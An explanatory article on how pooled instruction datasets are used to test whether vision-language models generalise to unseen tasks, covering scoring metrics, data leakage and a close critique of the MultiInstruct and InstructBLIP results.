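# Testing whether vision-language models generalise across tasks with pooled instruction datasets

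## How image datasets become one test of many tasks

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The same network can describe a photograph or answer a question about it, such as whether the dog is on the left or the right. Since about 2022, researchers have tested how far this flexibility goes by pooling dozens or hundreds of existing image datasets. They rewrite every record as a written request with an answer, train one model on part of the collection and score it on the rest. A task suite is a collection of this kind, with several kinds of task in one format.

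Older computer vision models needed no instruction, because each was built for one task. *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers fixed the task in the model's architecture. For example, a detection model ended in a component that could output only boxes, and a segmentation model ended in one that could output only masks. In a vision-language model, the task is part of the text input, so a user can change it by rewriting a sentence.

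Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, an adapter converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model produces an answer from the converted vectors and the user's text. The adapter can be as simple as a single matrix that multiplies the image features, as in LLaVA, an early model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

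Instruction tuning is a further round of training on examples that each consist of an instruction, an input and the wanted output. It adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the wanted answer, which is a product over the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words):

p(answer | image, instruction) = p(x₁ | image, instruction) × p(x₂ | image, instruction, x₁) × …

This formula does not separate the content of an answer from its form, so a model trained on one-word answers learns to give one-word answers along with whatever it learns about pictures.

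### One photograph, four tasks

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is Microsoft's collection of everyday photographs from Flickr, found by searching for pairs drawn from 80 object categories and various types of scene. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) added five captions for each picture, written by paid online workers. Other groups then added new annotations to the same pictures. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) added three questions per image and ten people's answers to each question. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) paired workers for a ten-round chat about each of some 120,000 photographs. The questioner could read a caption but not see the picture.

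One of those photographs has the caption "Two people are in a wheelchair and one is holding a racket". Researchers turn its records into prompts using instruction templates, which are written requests with blanks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 10 to 15 templates for every task, and three rows of the table below follow their wording. The classification row is an invented example modelled on *M³IT* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a suite of 40 datasets that uses a red rectangle to mark the object in question.

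| Task | Prompt that accompanies the photograph | Wanted answer | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Write a short description for the image. | Two people are in a wheelchair and one is holding a racket | CIDEr, ROUGE-L |
| Classification | Which object is in the red box? Options: (a) bench (b) tennis racket (c) umbrella (d) suitcase | tennis racket | accuracy |
| Question answering | Question: How many wheelchairs? Short answer: | One | agreement with ten people |
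| Dialogue | Dialog history: (the caption and two earlier questions with their answers). Question: Which one is holding a racket? Short answer: | The woman | mean reciprocal rank |

The dialogue prompt opens with the caption, so the wanted answer of one task is part of the input of another.

Instruction data can also be made without templates. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the captions and box coordinates of COCO images, without the pixels, and had it write 158,000 items in all, consisting of conversations, long descriptions and reasoning questions. *VIGC* (2023) notes that COCO also underlies OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, two question sets that require outside knowledge. M³IT includes both, along with COCO captions, three classification sets made from COCO, and the dialogues of Das and colleagues. A suite can therefore contain many more datasets than independent photo collections.

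### Scoring the answers

For classification the natural score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. A model that writes free text complicates this, because someone has to decide which answer it gave. The bluntest rule is exact match: the output counts only if it equals the reference string. Agrawal and colleagues softened the rule by using all ten human answers:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

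Suppose eight annotators answer "one" when asked how many wheelchairs there are, and two answer "two". Then "one" scores 1 and "two" scores 2/3. The comparison ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, but "one wheelchair" still scores 0 if nobody wrote that phrase. Agrawal and colleagues chose exact matching because 89% of the answers were single words, and because looser measures of similarity tend to group "left" with "right". According to a review of the field, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), more than 13% of the yes/no items in this dataset had both "yes" and "no" from more than three annotators, so either reply earned full marks.

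A second method avoids parsing free text. The evaluator supplies a list of candidate answers, computes the model's probability for each with the product formula above (in practice, its logarithm), and takes the most probable as the model's choice. The result still depends on how the candidates are worded. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.35, "yes" 0.30, "yeah" 0.15 and "yep" 0.10, the affirmative answers total 0.55, but the model is marked as choosing "no" when the only candidates are "yes" and "no". Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described this flaw in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* and addressed it by listing the allowed options in the prompt. Dai and colleagues instead widened the set of accepted words, for instance counting "true" with "yes". Length also affects the result, because a longer candidate's probability is a product of more factors below one and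 so tends to be lower unless the evaluator corrects for it.

Captions need a looser measure, since two people rarely describe a picture in the same words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both captions in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the model captions the photograph above "two people in a wheelchair holding a racket", all 8 words occur in order in the 12-word reference, so precision is 8/8 and recall is 8/12. COCO's formula, which weights recall somewhat more than precision, gives a score of 0.77.

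CIDEr, from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, compares word sequences of one to four words and gives rare ones more weight. Each sequence's frequency in a caption is multiplied by

log(number of images / number of images whose reference captions contain the sequence)

A sequence that occurs in the captions of every image gets a weight of zero (log 1), while a rarer one such as "holding a racket" gets a large weight. The score is the average cosine similarity between the weighted counts for the model's caption and those for each human caption. It measures how closely the model's caption resembles what most people write, which Vedantam and colleagues stress is different from what people like best.

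COCO's evaluation server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which multiplies the result by 10 and penalises differences in length. On the server, a caption 12 words longer than a reference keeps at most 14% of the score it would otherwise get against that reference, however accurate it is. When Chen and colleagues scored an extra human caption against the usual five, it got 0.854 on CIDEr-D and 0.484 on ROUGE-L. Papers usually multiply CIDEr by 100, which turns the human score into 85.4. Models often score above 100 on this scale, but that does not mean they describe pictures better than people do.

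For dialogue, Das and colleagues had models rank 100 candidate answers: the reply the human gave, answers to 50 similar questions, the 30 most popular answers, and random ones to fill the list. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the human reply. If that reply is ranked 1st, 2nd and 4th on three questions, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. Random ranking would score about 0.05, but a baseline that used only how common answers are reached 0.37 without the image or the question. Among the models that generate answers, one that used only the question reached 0.505 and the best one that also used the image and dialogue history reached 0.526, so most of that score did not depend on the picture.

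The measure also counts only one reply as correct, although the candidates can include both "yeah" and "yes", as *Image-Question-Answer Synergistic Network for Visual Dialog* (2019) notes. Four annotators therefore judged the relevance of every candidate in a later test set, so that a score could credit several right answers. Dai and colleagues kept using the reciprocal rank, arguing that the newer score favours vague replies.

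Some researchers use another model to grade open-ended answers. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade LLaVA's replies and reported that they scored 85.1% as high as GPT-4's own. GPT-4 had also written LLaVA's training conversations, so part of that figure may reflect a shared style.

These scores have different units, floors and ceilings, so a plain average of them has no clear meaning. Guessing scores 50% on a true/false test, 25% with four options and about 0.05 in the dialogue ranking. CIDEr-D, multiplied by 100, could reach 1,000. Dai and colleagues averaged two captioning sets with two question-answering sets and got 100.8 for one model, which would be impossible if all four scores were percentages. In this average, a gain of ten CIDEr points in captioning cancels a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy, though nobody has shown that the two are worth the same. Reporting each dataset's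 score separately avoids the problem. Rescaling each score between chance and human performance helps, if both are known.

### What can be new about a test

The weakest claim a test can support is that a model can handle new images. To test this, researchers tune the model on the training part of a dataset and score it on the test part. A dataset used this way is called held-in, and its questions, answer style and type of photograph stay the same between training and testing.

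Researchers exclude a held-out dataset from tuning, but they may tune the model on other datasets for the same kind of task. A model tuned on COCO captions and tested on captions from another collection is tested on new pictures and the work of new annotators, but it has already been trained to write captions. A held-out task is a stricter test because tuning includes no dataset of that kind, as when a model tuned only on captioning and classification is tested on dialogue.

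A concept can be new even when the task is familiar. A model may have been tuned on thousands of counting questions without an astrolabe appearing in any of the images. All these labels describe only the tuning data. The vision encoder and the language model were trained earlier on far larger collections, often from the web, which may well have included astrolabes.

Withholding whole tasks became established practice with text-only models. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 text datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, wrote ten templates for each dataset, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model they named FLAN. They counted a dataset as unseen only if tuning had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. Bosma and Wei (2021) explained in *Introducing FLAN* that training on one question-answering dataset might help with another, which would skew the result. This method takes a lot of compute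 because every cluster under test needs a separately tuned model.

Tasks in different clusters could still be closely related. One cluster was natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and another was paraphrase detection, where it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Because two sentences with the same meaning follow from each other, Wei and colleagues removed the paraphrase data from training when they tested inference, and vice versa. They also conceded that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective.

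FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither got worked examples in the prompt. Scores on withheld task clusters generally rose as the training mix included more clusters. When Wei and colleagues tuned on the same data without instructions, performance on withheld tasks was substantially worse, which suggests that the instructions contributed to the gains, not just the variety of data. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, tuning lowered scores on withheld tasks. FLAN also beat its untuned version on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to finishing a sentence.

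Bosma and Wei acknowledge that FLAN was not the first model trained on instructions. *Multitask-prompted training enables zero-shot task generalization* describes a similar text-only experiment with completely held-out tasks. MultiInstruct extended this approach to images in 2022.

### Four ways a result can mislead

Task leakage occurs when a training task largely covers a supposedly unseen task under another name, wording or format. An example is withholding visual entailment (judging whether a sentence fits a picture) while training on image-text matching. The paraphrase problem in FLAN is the text-only counterpart.

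Image overlap means that the same or nearly the same image appears in both training and test data, with or without its answer. For example, the wheelchair photograph appears in a captioning set used for tuning, and a slightly cropped copy appears in a counting test.

Contamination means that all or part of a test item was in the model's training data at any stage. For example, a web page reprints 200 questions from a benchmark, and a crawler collects the page years before anyone tunes the model.

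A format effect is a change in score caused by the form or length of the answer rather than by how well the model understands the image. For example, if two models both recognise a heron, but one replies "heron" and the other "This is a heron standing in water", exact-match scoring credits only the first.

Scoring can also penalise short answers. Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite short reference answers as full sentences, then scored models with ROUGE-L. In their sample item, the reference is "Baz Luhrmann has planned a film adaptation of the book The Great Gatsby". The correct reply "The Great Gatsby" would score 0.34 under COCO's version of the formula. On OK-VQA, InstructBLIP, which was tuned largely on short answers, scored 7.1 out of 100, while Li and colleagues' own model, which was trained on full sentences, scored 27.5. InstructBLIP's tuning data included OK-VQA, so unfamiliarity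 with the task is unlikely to explain the gap, and much of it is probably due to answer length.

Leaks also differ in what they contain. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, distinguish image-only leaks from full leaks, which include both the image and its labels. Vision-language models can also be affected by text-only leaks, where a question and its answer appear without the image. A full or text-only leak can let a model reproduce a memorised answer. An image-only leak makes the model familiar with the image, but the benefit is harder to predict. Ramos and colleagues found that leaks usually raise scores but can lower them when an image's training labels differ from its test labels.

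Pooled suites make these distinctions harder to draw. Suppose the training data include the wheelchair photograph with its caption, and the test asks whether anyone in it is holding a racket. The caption contains the answer, even though no test question has leaked and a search for matching text would find nothing.

Das and colleagues faced this problem while building their dataset. Every dialogue begins with the picture's human-written caption, so publishing dialogues about COCO's test images would have revealed captions withheld for the captioning benchmark. They didn't use those images and planned to test on other, similar photographs instead. The later version of the dataset uses 10,000 new COCO-like pictures from Flickr for validation and testing.

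## MultiInstruct: withholding whole groups of tasks

In *MultiInstruct*, Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) pooled 21 datasets into 62 tasks in ten groups, tuned a model on 53 of the tasks and tested it on the other nine.

Xu and colleagues took 34 of the tasks from existing research and derived 28 more from the same annotations. For example, Visual Genome is a large collection of photographs with boxes drawn around regions and a phrase describing each. One box and its phrase can supply five tasks: write the phrase for the box, find the box for the phrase, judge whether the two match, pick the right phrase from a list, or pick the right box from a list. The first two were established tasks, and the other three are derived. The derived tasks were meant to teach simpler skills that the harder tasks require.

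MultiInstruct's tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Six derived tasks involve only questions about boxes, such as whether two overlap or how large one is. The prompt contains the boxes' coordinates, so a model could answer all six without the picture.

Two experts wrote five instructions for each task. Each drafted two or three, and then they checked each other's wording. A typical template is "Given the region <REGION> in the image, generate a caption for that region", where the region's coordinates replace <REGION>.

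### The model and the split

The base model was OFA ("One For All"), which Wang, Yang and colleagues built at Alibaba (*OFA*, 2022). It has an encoder that reads the image and text together and a decoder that writes the output. Its vocabulary includes location tokens as well as words, so it can output a bounding box as four coordinates. Pretraining had already covered captioning, question answering, finding and describing regions, and judging whether a caption fits a picture, each with a fixed instruction.

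Xu and colleagues used the version with 472 million parameters. They took up to 10,000 examples from each training task, shuffled them together and trained for three passes. For each example, they chose one of the task's five instructions at random. For classification, the prompt listed the options and the model had to write one out.

To choose the unseen tasks, Xu and colleagues withheld the whole commonsense reasoning group, which has four tasks:

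- Visual Entailment: does a sentence follow from a picture?
- Commonsense VQA: multiple-choice questions about what is going on in a scene.
- Visual Spatial Reasoning: is a statement such as "The cow is ahead of the person" true of a photograph?
- NLVR (Natural Language for Visual Reasoning): is a statement about coloured shapes true of a computer-drawn image?

MultiInstruct also withheld five tasks from two groups that were otherwise used for training. Text VQA (questions about writing in a picture) and Grounded VQA (questions answered by choosing a box) came from the question-answering group. Visual Text Extraction (copying out the words on a meme), Visual Dialogue and Disaster Type Classification came from a miscellaneous group.

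An earlier draft of the suite had 47 tasks, 40 for training and seven for testing. Tasks that two researchers in language processing judged to need simple or common skills went into training, and those they judged to need complex skills went into testing. In that draft, Visual Spatial Reasoning and NLVR were training tasks, and OK-VQA, a set of questions requiring outside knowledge, was a test task. The final suite moved Visual Spatial Reasoning and NLVR to testing and OK-VQA to training.

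### Results before and after tuning

The table shows the draft's results for OFA tuned on 40 tasks. Each entry gives the average score over the five instructions, the standard deviation, and the best instruction's score in brackets.

| Unseen task | Measure | OFA before tuning | OFA after tuning | Guessing among the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Entailment | accuracy | 41.9 ± 11.0 (50.0) | 54.3 ± 0.7 (54.8) | 33 |
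| Commonsense VQA | accuracy | 0.4 ± 0.3 (0.7) | 31.1 ± 1.1 (31.9) | 25 |
| Grounded VQA | accuracy | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.0) | 42.0 ± 29.4 (63.9) | 25 |
| Text VQA | ROUGE-L | 9.3 ± 5.4 (15.2) | 20.3 ± 5.8 (25.1) | none |
| OK-VQA | ROUGE-L | 24.1 ± 10.3 (31.5) | 30.3 ± 1.8 (32.6) | none |
| Visual Text Extraction | ROUGE-L | 17.6 ± 16.8 (36.3) | 28.2 ± 25.6 (56.6) | none |
| Visual Dialogue | ROUGE-L | 28.7 ± 9.8 (45.5) | 34.8 ± 6.6 (46.6) | none |

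Every average rose, but much of the increase comes from learning to give a valid answer. Xu and colleagues found that untuned OFA scored zero on Grounded VQA because it produced no boxes. The tuned model averaged 42%, and 64% with its best instruction. Both scores are well above guessing, so it had learned more than the format.

The result on Commonsense VQA is less impressive. Accuracy rose by almost 31 points, but the tuned model ended only six points above random guessing. Before tuning, the model had a ROUGE-L score of 15 and an accuracy of 0.4%, so its replies shared some words with the right option but almost never reproduced it.

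On OK-VQA and Visual Dialogue, tuning barely raised the score with the best instruction (from 31.5 to 32.6 and from 45.5 to 46.6) and mainly helped with instructions that had worked badly. On Text VQA and Visual Text Extraction, the score with the best instruction rose by 10 and 20 points. These gains are better evidence of a new ability, although ROUGE-L also rises when a model stops padding its replies.

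OFA already scored well above chance on Visual Entailment before instruction tuning. Tuning raised its score with the best instruction by five points, to 54.8%. When Wang and colleagues trained the same size of OFA directly on that dataset, it reached 90.2%, though their version also received a written caption of the picture.

### Two tasks where a constant answer does as well

The final suite added two binary-choice tasks, and on both the tuned model got the same score as it would by always answering "true".

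The tuned model averaged 53.90% on Visual Spatial Reasoning. The standard test set has 2,195 items, and 1,181 of the statements are true according to *CREG* (2026), a later study that reuses the dataset. A model could therefore score 53.8% by always answering "true", without looking at the pictures. On NLVR the tuned model averaged 56.18%. *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017), which introduced that dataset, reports that always answering "true" scores 56.16% on the public test set.

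OFA could have reached these scores without giving the same answer every time, but they are no evidence that it understood the pictures. The tasks are not impossible. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) found that people scored 95.4% and models trained on the task about 70%. The best image-based model that Suhr and colleagues trained on NLVR scored 66%.

However, the spatial result looks like a large success when compared only with untuned OFA, which averaged 35.29%, with a standard deviation of 22.21 between instructions. That average is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The untuned model may have been systematically wrong, but more likely many of its replies were neither "true" nor "false". For example, the average and spread would be almost exactly those reported if three instructions scored about 53% and two scored about 8%.

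Wang and colleagues had warned that OFA may write labels outside the permitted set, and they restricted its output to valid labels in their own classification tests. They also found that a slight change to a prompt could alter its performance drastically. OFA was pretrained to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a caption fits a picture. If it replied "yes" to a spatial statement when the expected answer was "true", exact matching would mark it wrong.

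### Instructions or task names

Part of the gain might come from practising many tasks, whether or not the model uses the instructions. To check, Xu and colleagues tuned another copy of OFA on the same examples but replaced each instruction with the name of the task. They kept the markers that set off the list of options, so this copy could learn the same answer format.

On Visual Entailment and Disaster Type Classification, the model tuned with task names scored higher than the average of the model tuned with instructions. Multitask training and a list of options were evidently enough for these two classification tasks, since the options in the prompt already indicate much of what the model has to do. In FLAN, removing the instructions had substantially hurt performance on withheld tasks. Dai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with InstructBLIP.

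A task name is also a short instruction. A model that can interpret the words "Disaster Type Classification" has a rough description of what to do, so this comparison can't separate following an instruction from having none.

### Sensitivity to wording

OFA's scores depended so much on the wording that Xu and colleagues introduced a measure of it, which they called Sensitivity. For each task *t* they took the model's score under each of the five instructions, then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those five scores. Sensitivity is the average over the set of tasks *T*:

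Sensitivity = (1 / |T|) × Σₜ (σₜ / μₜ)

Lower values are better, and the published figures are multiplied by 100. (The draft prints the fraction upside down, but its numbers only come out with σ on top.)

On Visual Spatial Reasoning, untuned OFA's ratio is 22.21 / 35.29, or 62.9 on this scale. After tuning it is 1.38 / 53.90, or 2.6. Across the draft's seven unseen tasks, the tuned model's ratios were:

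| Task | σ / μ, × 100 |
|---|---|
| Visual Entailment | 1.2 |
| Commonsense VQA (ROUGE-L) | 1.3 |
| OK-VQA | 6.0 |
| Visual Dialogue | 19.0 |
| Text VQA | 28.3 |
| Grounded VQA | 70.0 |
| Visual Text Extraction | 91.0 |

Their average is 30.97, the figure Xu and colleagues report. Grounded VQA and Visual Text Extraction account for about three quarters of it, so the tuned model was consistent on some tasks but still erratic on others.

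The measure has two weaknesses. A model that always answers "true" has a Sensitivity of zero on a true/false task, the best possible value, so the drop from 62.9 to 2.6 could come from a model that ignores both the picture and the statement. Sensitivity is also divided by the mean, so rising scores can lower it even when the standard deviation grows. On Visual Text Extraction, tuning raised the standard deviation from 16.8 to 25.6 points, but Sensitivity fell from 95.5 to 91.0 because the mean rose by a slightly larger proportion. Xu and colleagues also report the mean and standard deviation separately, which avoids this second problem.

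### More instructions, more tasks, more text

Xu and colleagues tested whether five instructions per task were better than one. In the draft, OFA tuned with one instruction per task averaged 34.66 across the seven unseen tasks, with a Sensitivity of 39.86. With five instructions, the average rose to 37.20 and Sensitivity fell to 30.97. The amount of training data was otherwise the same, so the variety of wording is a plausible cause. However, the gain of 2.5 points is small, and they ran each experiment only once. The average also mixes ROUGE-L with accuracy, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

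Xu and colleagues also added the training groups in steps. According to their slides, they began with question answering and image understanding, then added the tasks about regions and captions, then a mixture of temporal ordering, miscellaneous and image-text matching tasks, and finally visual relationships and region understanding. The average score on unseen tasks rose and Sensitivity fell as the number of tasks grew. But each new task added up to 10,000 examples, so the model also trained on more data. Isolating the effect of variety would require keeping the total number of examples fixed while adding tasks. Because they added the groups in only one order, we also can't tell from the results which group mattered most.

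Tuning on text-only instructions helped only when it was combined with tuning on image tasks. Xu and colleagues tuned OFA on Natural Instructions, a much larger collection of language tasks, and its average on Visual Entailment fell from 41.9% to 14.9%. The weight that the model's text positions gave to image positions also dropped in every layer of the encoder. When they tuned on Natural Instructions first and MultiInstruct afterwards, most of the damage disappeared and some scores exceeded those from MultiInstruct alone. Visual Text Extraction rose from 28.2 to 49.2, and by the formula above, Sensitivity over the seven tasks fell from 31.0 to 13.8.

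### How unseen were the unseen tasks?

Xu and colleagues state that the test tasks overlap neither with OFA's pretraining tasks nor with the training tasks in the suite. They argue that the test tasks require different skills or outputs. For example, Text VQA requires reading, and the answer in Grounded VQA is a region instead of words. The two experts also reviewed the whole list and removed tasks that overlapped with others.

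FLAN's stricter rule withholds a whole group of tasks at a time, and only the four commonsense tasks meet it. Text VQA and Grounded VQA do not, because the model trained on four other question-answering tasks. The three miscellaneous tasks also fail, but this matters less because the tasks in that group don't share a common skill.

The lists of tasks and datasets in the appendix of *MultiInstruct* (2022) make it possible to look for closer relatives, and for shared photographs.

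| Unseen task | Source of its images | Closest training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded VQA | COCO and Visual Genome | questions with text answers about the same collection of photographs; choosing the box that fits a caption |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning | COCO | questions about position; naming the relationship between two boxes |
| Visual Dialogue | COCO, with new Flickr photographs in the later test set | question answering; captioning |
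| Text VQA | Open Images | question answering; finding a given text in a picture |
| Visual Entailment | Flickr | judging whether a text matches an image; checking a claim against an image and its context |
| Commonsense VQA | film scenes | multiple-choice question answering |
| NLVR | computer-drawn shapes | judging whether a text matches an image; counting |
| Visual Text Extraction | memes | judging whether a region contains a given text |
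| Disaster Type Classification | social media | recognising scenes |

Grounded VQA has the most overlap. It comes from Visual7W, the only dataset that supplies both a training task and an unseen one. *Visual7W* (2015) describes a single pool of 47,300 COCO photographs, with some questions answered in words and others answered by choosing one of four boxes. MultiInstruct trains on the questions answered in words and tests on those answered with boxes. The questions answered in words also appear in Visual Genome, as *Visual Question Answering* points out, and Visual Genome's questions are used in another training task and in OFA's pretraining. The model had also practised choosing a box from a list when given a caption, so only choosing one when given a question was new.

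At least 37 of the 53 training tasks use photographs from COCO or Visual Genome, so image overlap is likely for Visual Spatial Reasoning as well. Liu, Emerson and Collier took its pictures from COCO's training and validation sets, which together hold 123,287 images. At least 19 training tasks use COCO photographs, and a task that took 10,000 different images at random from those two sets would include about 8% of the pictures in the spatial test. Wang and colleagues removed the test images of their own benchmarks from OFA's pretraining data, but those benchmarks did not include Visual Spatial Reasoning, which came out three months later. The pretraining data also included Open Images, the source of the pictures in Text VQA.

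Overlap with the training tasks does not always raise a score. Visual Spatial Reasoning shares its photographs with many training tasks and closely resembles some of them, but the tuned model did no better than always giving the same answer. The gain on Grounded VQA was large, but before tuning the model had failed to answer in the required format, so the results can't show how much the familiar photographs contributed.

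Visual Entailment is the clearest case of possible task leakage. MultiInstruct withholds it but trains on image-text matching, which Xu and colleagues derived by pairing COCO pictures with captions and asking whether they match. OFA had also learned a version of image-text matching in pretraining. Matching covers much of Visual Entailment but not all of it, because entailment adds a third possible answer for sentences that the picture neither supports nor contradicts.

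Derived tasks can undermine a split. For example, someone who withholds captioning may not notice that a matching task contains the same captions, because it has a different name and a one-word answer. In MultiInstruct, 27 of the 28 derived tasks are used for training, and the other, Visual Text Extraction, comes from a dataset that no training task uses, so no derived test task reuses training annotations. But each derived task widens the range of skills that the model has practised, so more of the supposedly unseen tasks are partly familiar.

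## InstructBLIP: 13 datasets for training and 13 for testing

MultiInstruct's base model had fewer than half a billion parameters, and on two unseen tasks it did no better than always giving the same answer. In 2023 Dai and colleagues, from Salesforce Research and universities in Hong Kong and Singapore, ran a similar test with language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They sorted 26 datasets into 11 categories, tuned their model, InstructBLIP, on 13 datasets and tested it on the other 13.

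| Category | Training datasets | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | COCO Caption, Web CapFilt | NoCaps, Flickr30K |
| Captioning that requires reading | TextCaps | none |
| Question answering | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
| Questions requiring outside knowledge | OK-VQA, A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
| Questions that require reading | OCR-VQA | TextVQA |
| Writing a question for a given answer | adapted from the question sets above | none |
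| LLaVA's GPT-4-written instructions | conversations, descriptions, reasoning | none |
| Visual reasoning | none | GQA, Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), IconQA |
| Video question answering | none | MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA, iVQA |
| Visual dialogue | none | Visual Dialog |
| Image classification | none | HatefulMemes |

Five of the test datasets belong to categories that also have training data, so they measure how well the model performs on new datasets for a type of task it was trained on. The other eight belong to the four categories that Dai and colleagues withheld from training.

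InstructBLIP's appendix describes only eight distinct training datasets. The total of 13 probably counts LLaVA's three parts separately and counts three of the question-answering datasets a second time, with question and answer swapped.

### How the instruction reaches the image features

InstructBLIP starts from the weights of BLIP-2, an earlier Salesforce model that joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model through an adapter called the Q-Former (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). The adapter holds 32 learned vectors, called queries. Each query takes a weighted mixture of the encoder's image features, and the 32 results go to the language model ahead of the user's text. In BLIP-2, the results for a given image are the same whatever the user asks.

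Dai and colleagues also feed the instruction into the Q-Former, where its words interact with the queries. A question about a wheelchair can then change which parts of the picture the queries draw on. Tuning changes only the Q-Former, not the image encoder or the language model. It therefore can't add facts to the language model, but it can affect the form of the answers because the Q-Former's output is part of the language model's input.

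Some of the results depend on feeding the instruction to the Q-Former. When Dai and colleagues tuned on the same data without doing this, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 32.7% to 25.1% on VizWiz and from 50.0% to 45.8% on IconQA. Untuned BLIP-2 scored 29.8% and 45.5%, so without the change to the adapter, tuning on the pooled data lowered accuracy on VizWiz and barely raised it on IconQA.

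### Square-root sampling

The training datasets differ enormously in size. If every dataset supplied the same number of examples, the model would repeat the small ones too often and overfit them. If every record had the same chance of selection, the large datasets would crowd out the small ones. Dai and colleagues chose a compromise. With *D* datasets of sizes S₁ to S_D, the probability of drawing the next example from dataset *d* is

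p_d = √S_d / (√S₁ + √S₂ + … + √S_D)

Suppose the only training datasets were OCR-VQA, with 800,000 questions, and OK-VQA, with 9,000. The square roots of their sizes are about 894 and 95, so square-root sampling would draw 95/989, or 9.6%, of the examples from OK-VQA. Sampling in proportion to size would draw 1.1%. With square-root sampling, each OK-VQA question would come up about nine times as often as each OCR-VQA question.

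Dai and colleagues then adjusted some datasets' weights by hand, raising OK-VQA's and lowering that of A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions. Removing the balancing lowered the smallest model's scores on five test datasets by between 0.1 and 4.4 points, generally less than removing the instruction from the Q-Former did.

### Gains on known and unseen tasks

The table compares BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP when both use FlanT5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The last column gives InstructBLIP's gain as a percentage of BLIP-2's score.

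| Test dataset | Task seen in training? | Measure | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCaps | yes | CIDEr | 104.5 | 119.9 | 15% |
| Flickr30K | yes | CIDEr | 76.1 | 84.5 | 11% |
| VizWiz | yes | accuracy | 29.8 | 32.7 | 10% |
| ScienceQA | yes | accuracy | 54.9 | 70.4 | 28% |
| TextVQA | yes | accuracy | 43.1 | 46.6 | 8% |
| GQA | no | accuracy | 44.0 | 48.4 | 10% |
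| VSR | no | accuracy | 60.5 | 64.8 | 7% |
| IconQA | no | accuracy | 45.5 | 50.0 | 10% |
| MSVD-QA | no | accuracy | 33.7 | 43.4 | 29% |
| MSRVTT-QA | no | accuracy | 16.2 | 25.0 | 54% |
| iVQA | no | accuracy | 40.4 | 53.1 | 31% |
| Visual Dialog | no | reciprocal rank × 100 | 45.7 | 46.6 | 2% |
| HatefulMemes | no | AUC | 53.0 | 56.6 | 7% |

Every score rose, by 17% on average. (Dai and colleagues give 15.0%, which doesn't match the average of the 13 gains in their table.) Surprisingly, the unseen tasks gained more than the known ones, 19% against 14%. The three video datasets account for this. Without them, the average gain on unseen tasks is only 7%. The same pattern appears with all four language models:

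| Language model | Known tasks (5 datasets) | Unseen tasks with still images (5) | Video (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL | 14% | 7% | 38% |
| FlanT5-XXL | 11% | 5% | 31% |
| Vicuna-7B | 20% | 13% | 119% |
| Vicuna-13B | 25% | 8% | 120% |

Relative gains don't account for the score that guessing would get. HatefulMemes uses AUC, the chance that the model rates a random hateful meme as more hateful than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50. A rise from 53.0 to 56.6 is a relative gain of only 7%, but it more than doubles the margin over guessing.

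Much of Vicuna's large improvement on video questions probably came from learning the expected answer format. On iVQA, untuned BLIP-2 scored 27.5% with Vicuna-7B and 40.4% with FlanT5-XL. After tuning, the two versions scored 52.2% and 53.1%. Both use the same image encoder, so the untuned Vicuna version probably wasn't that much worse at recognising what was in the videos. Dai and colleagues point out that FlanT5 was trained on many multiple-choice and classification datasets, while Vicuna was trained on open-ended conversation. Vicuna therefore had more to learn about giving short answers.

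InstructBLIP's gain on NoCaps depends on which BLIP-2 result is used as the baseline. Dai and colleagues list scores of 98.4 to 107.5 for BLIP-2 with four language models, but Li and colleagues had reported 121.6, slightly above the 119.9 and 120.0 of the two FlanT5 versions of InstructBLIP. The higher BLIP-2 score most likely comes from a version with extra training on COCO captions. InstructBLIP's training data also include COCO captions, so training on captions alone could explain most of its gain on NoCaps.

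### The claim of best results on every dataset

Dai and colleagues write that InstructBLIP achieves the best zero-shot result (without training on the dataset being tested) on all 13 datasets, but their table shows this for only 12. The exception is VSR, where BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL scored 68.2%. Tuning lowered that model's score to 65.6%, the highest of any InstructBLIP version. The 12 best results are spread across all four versions.

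The paper also describes InstructBLIP as consistently ahead of BLIP-2 by a significant margin. InstructBLIP is ahead in 51 of the 52 comparisons, but on Visual Dialog it leads by only 0.3 points with either Vicuna model.

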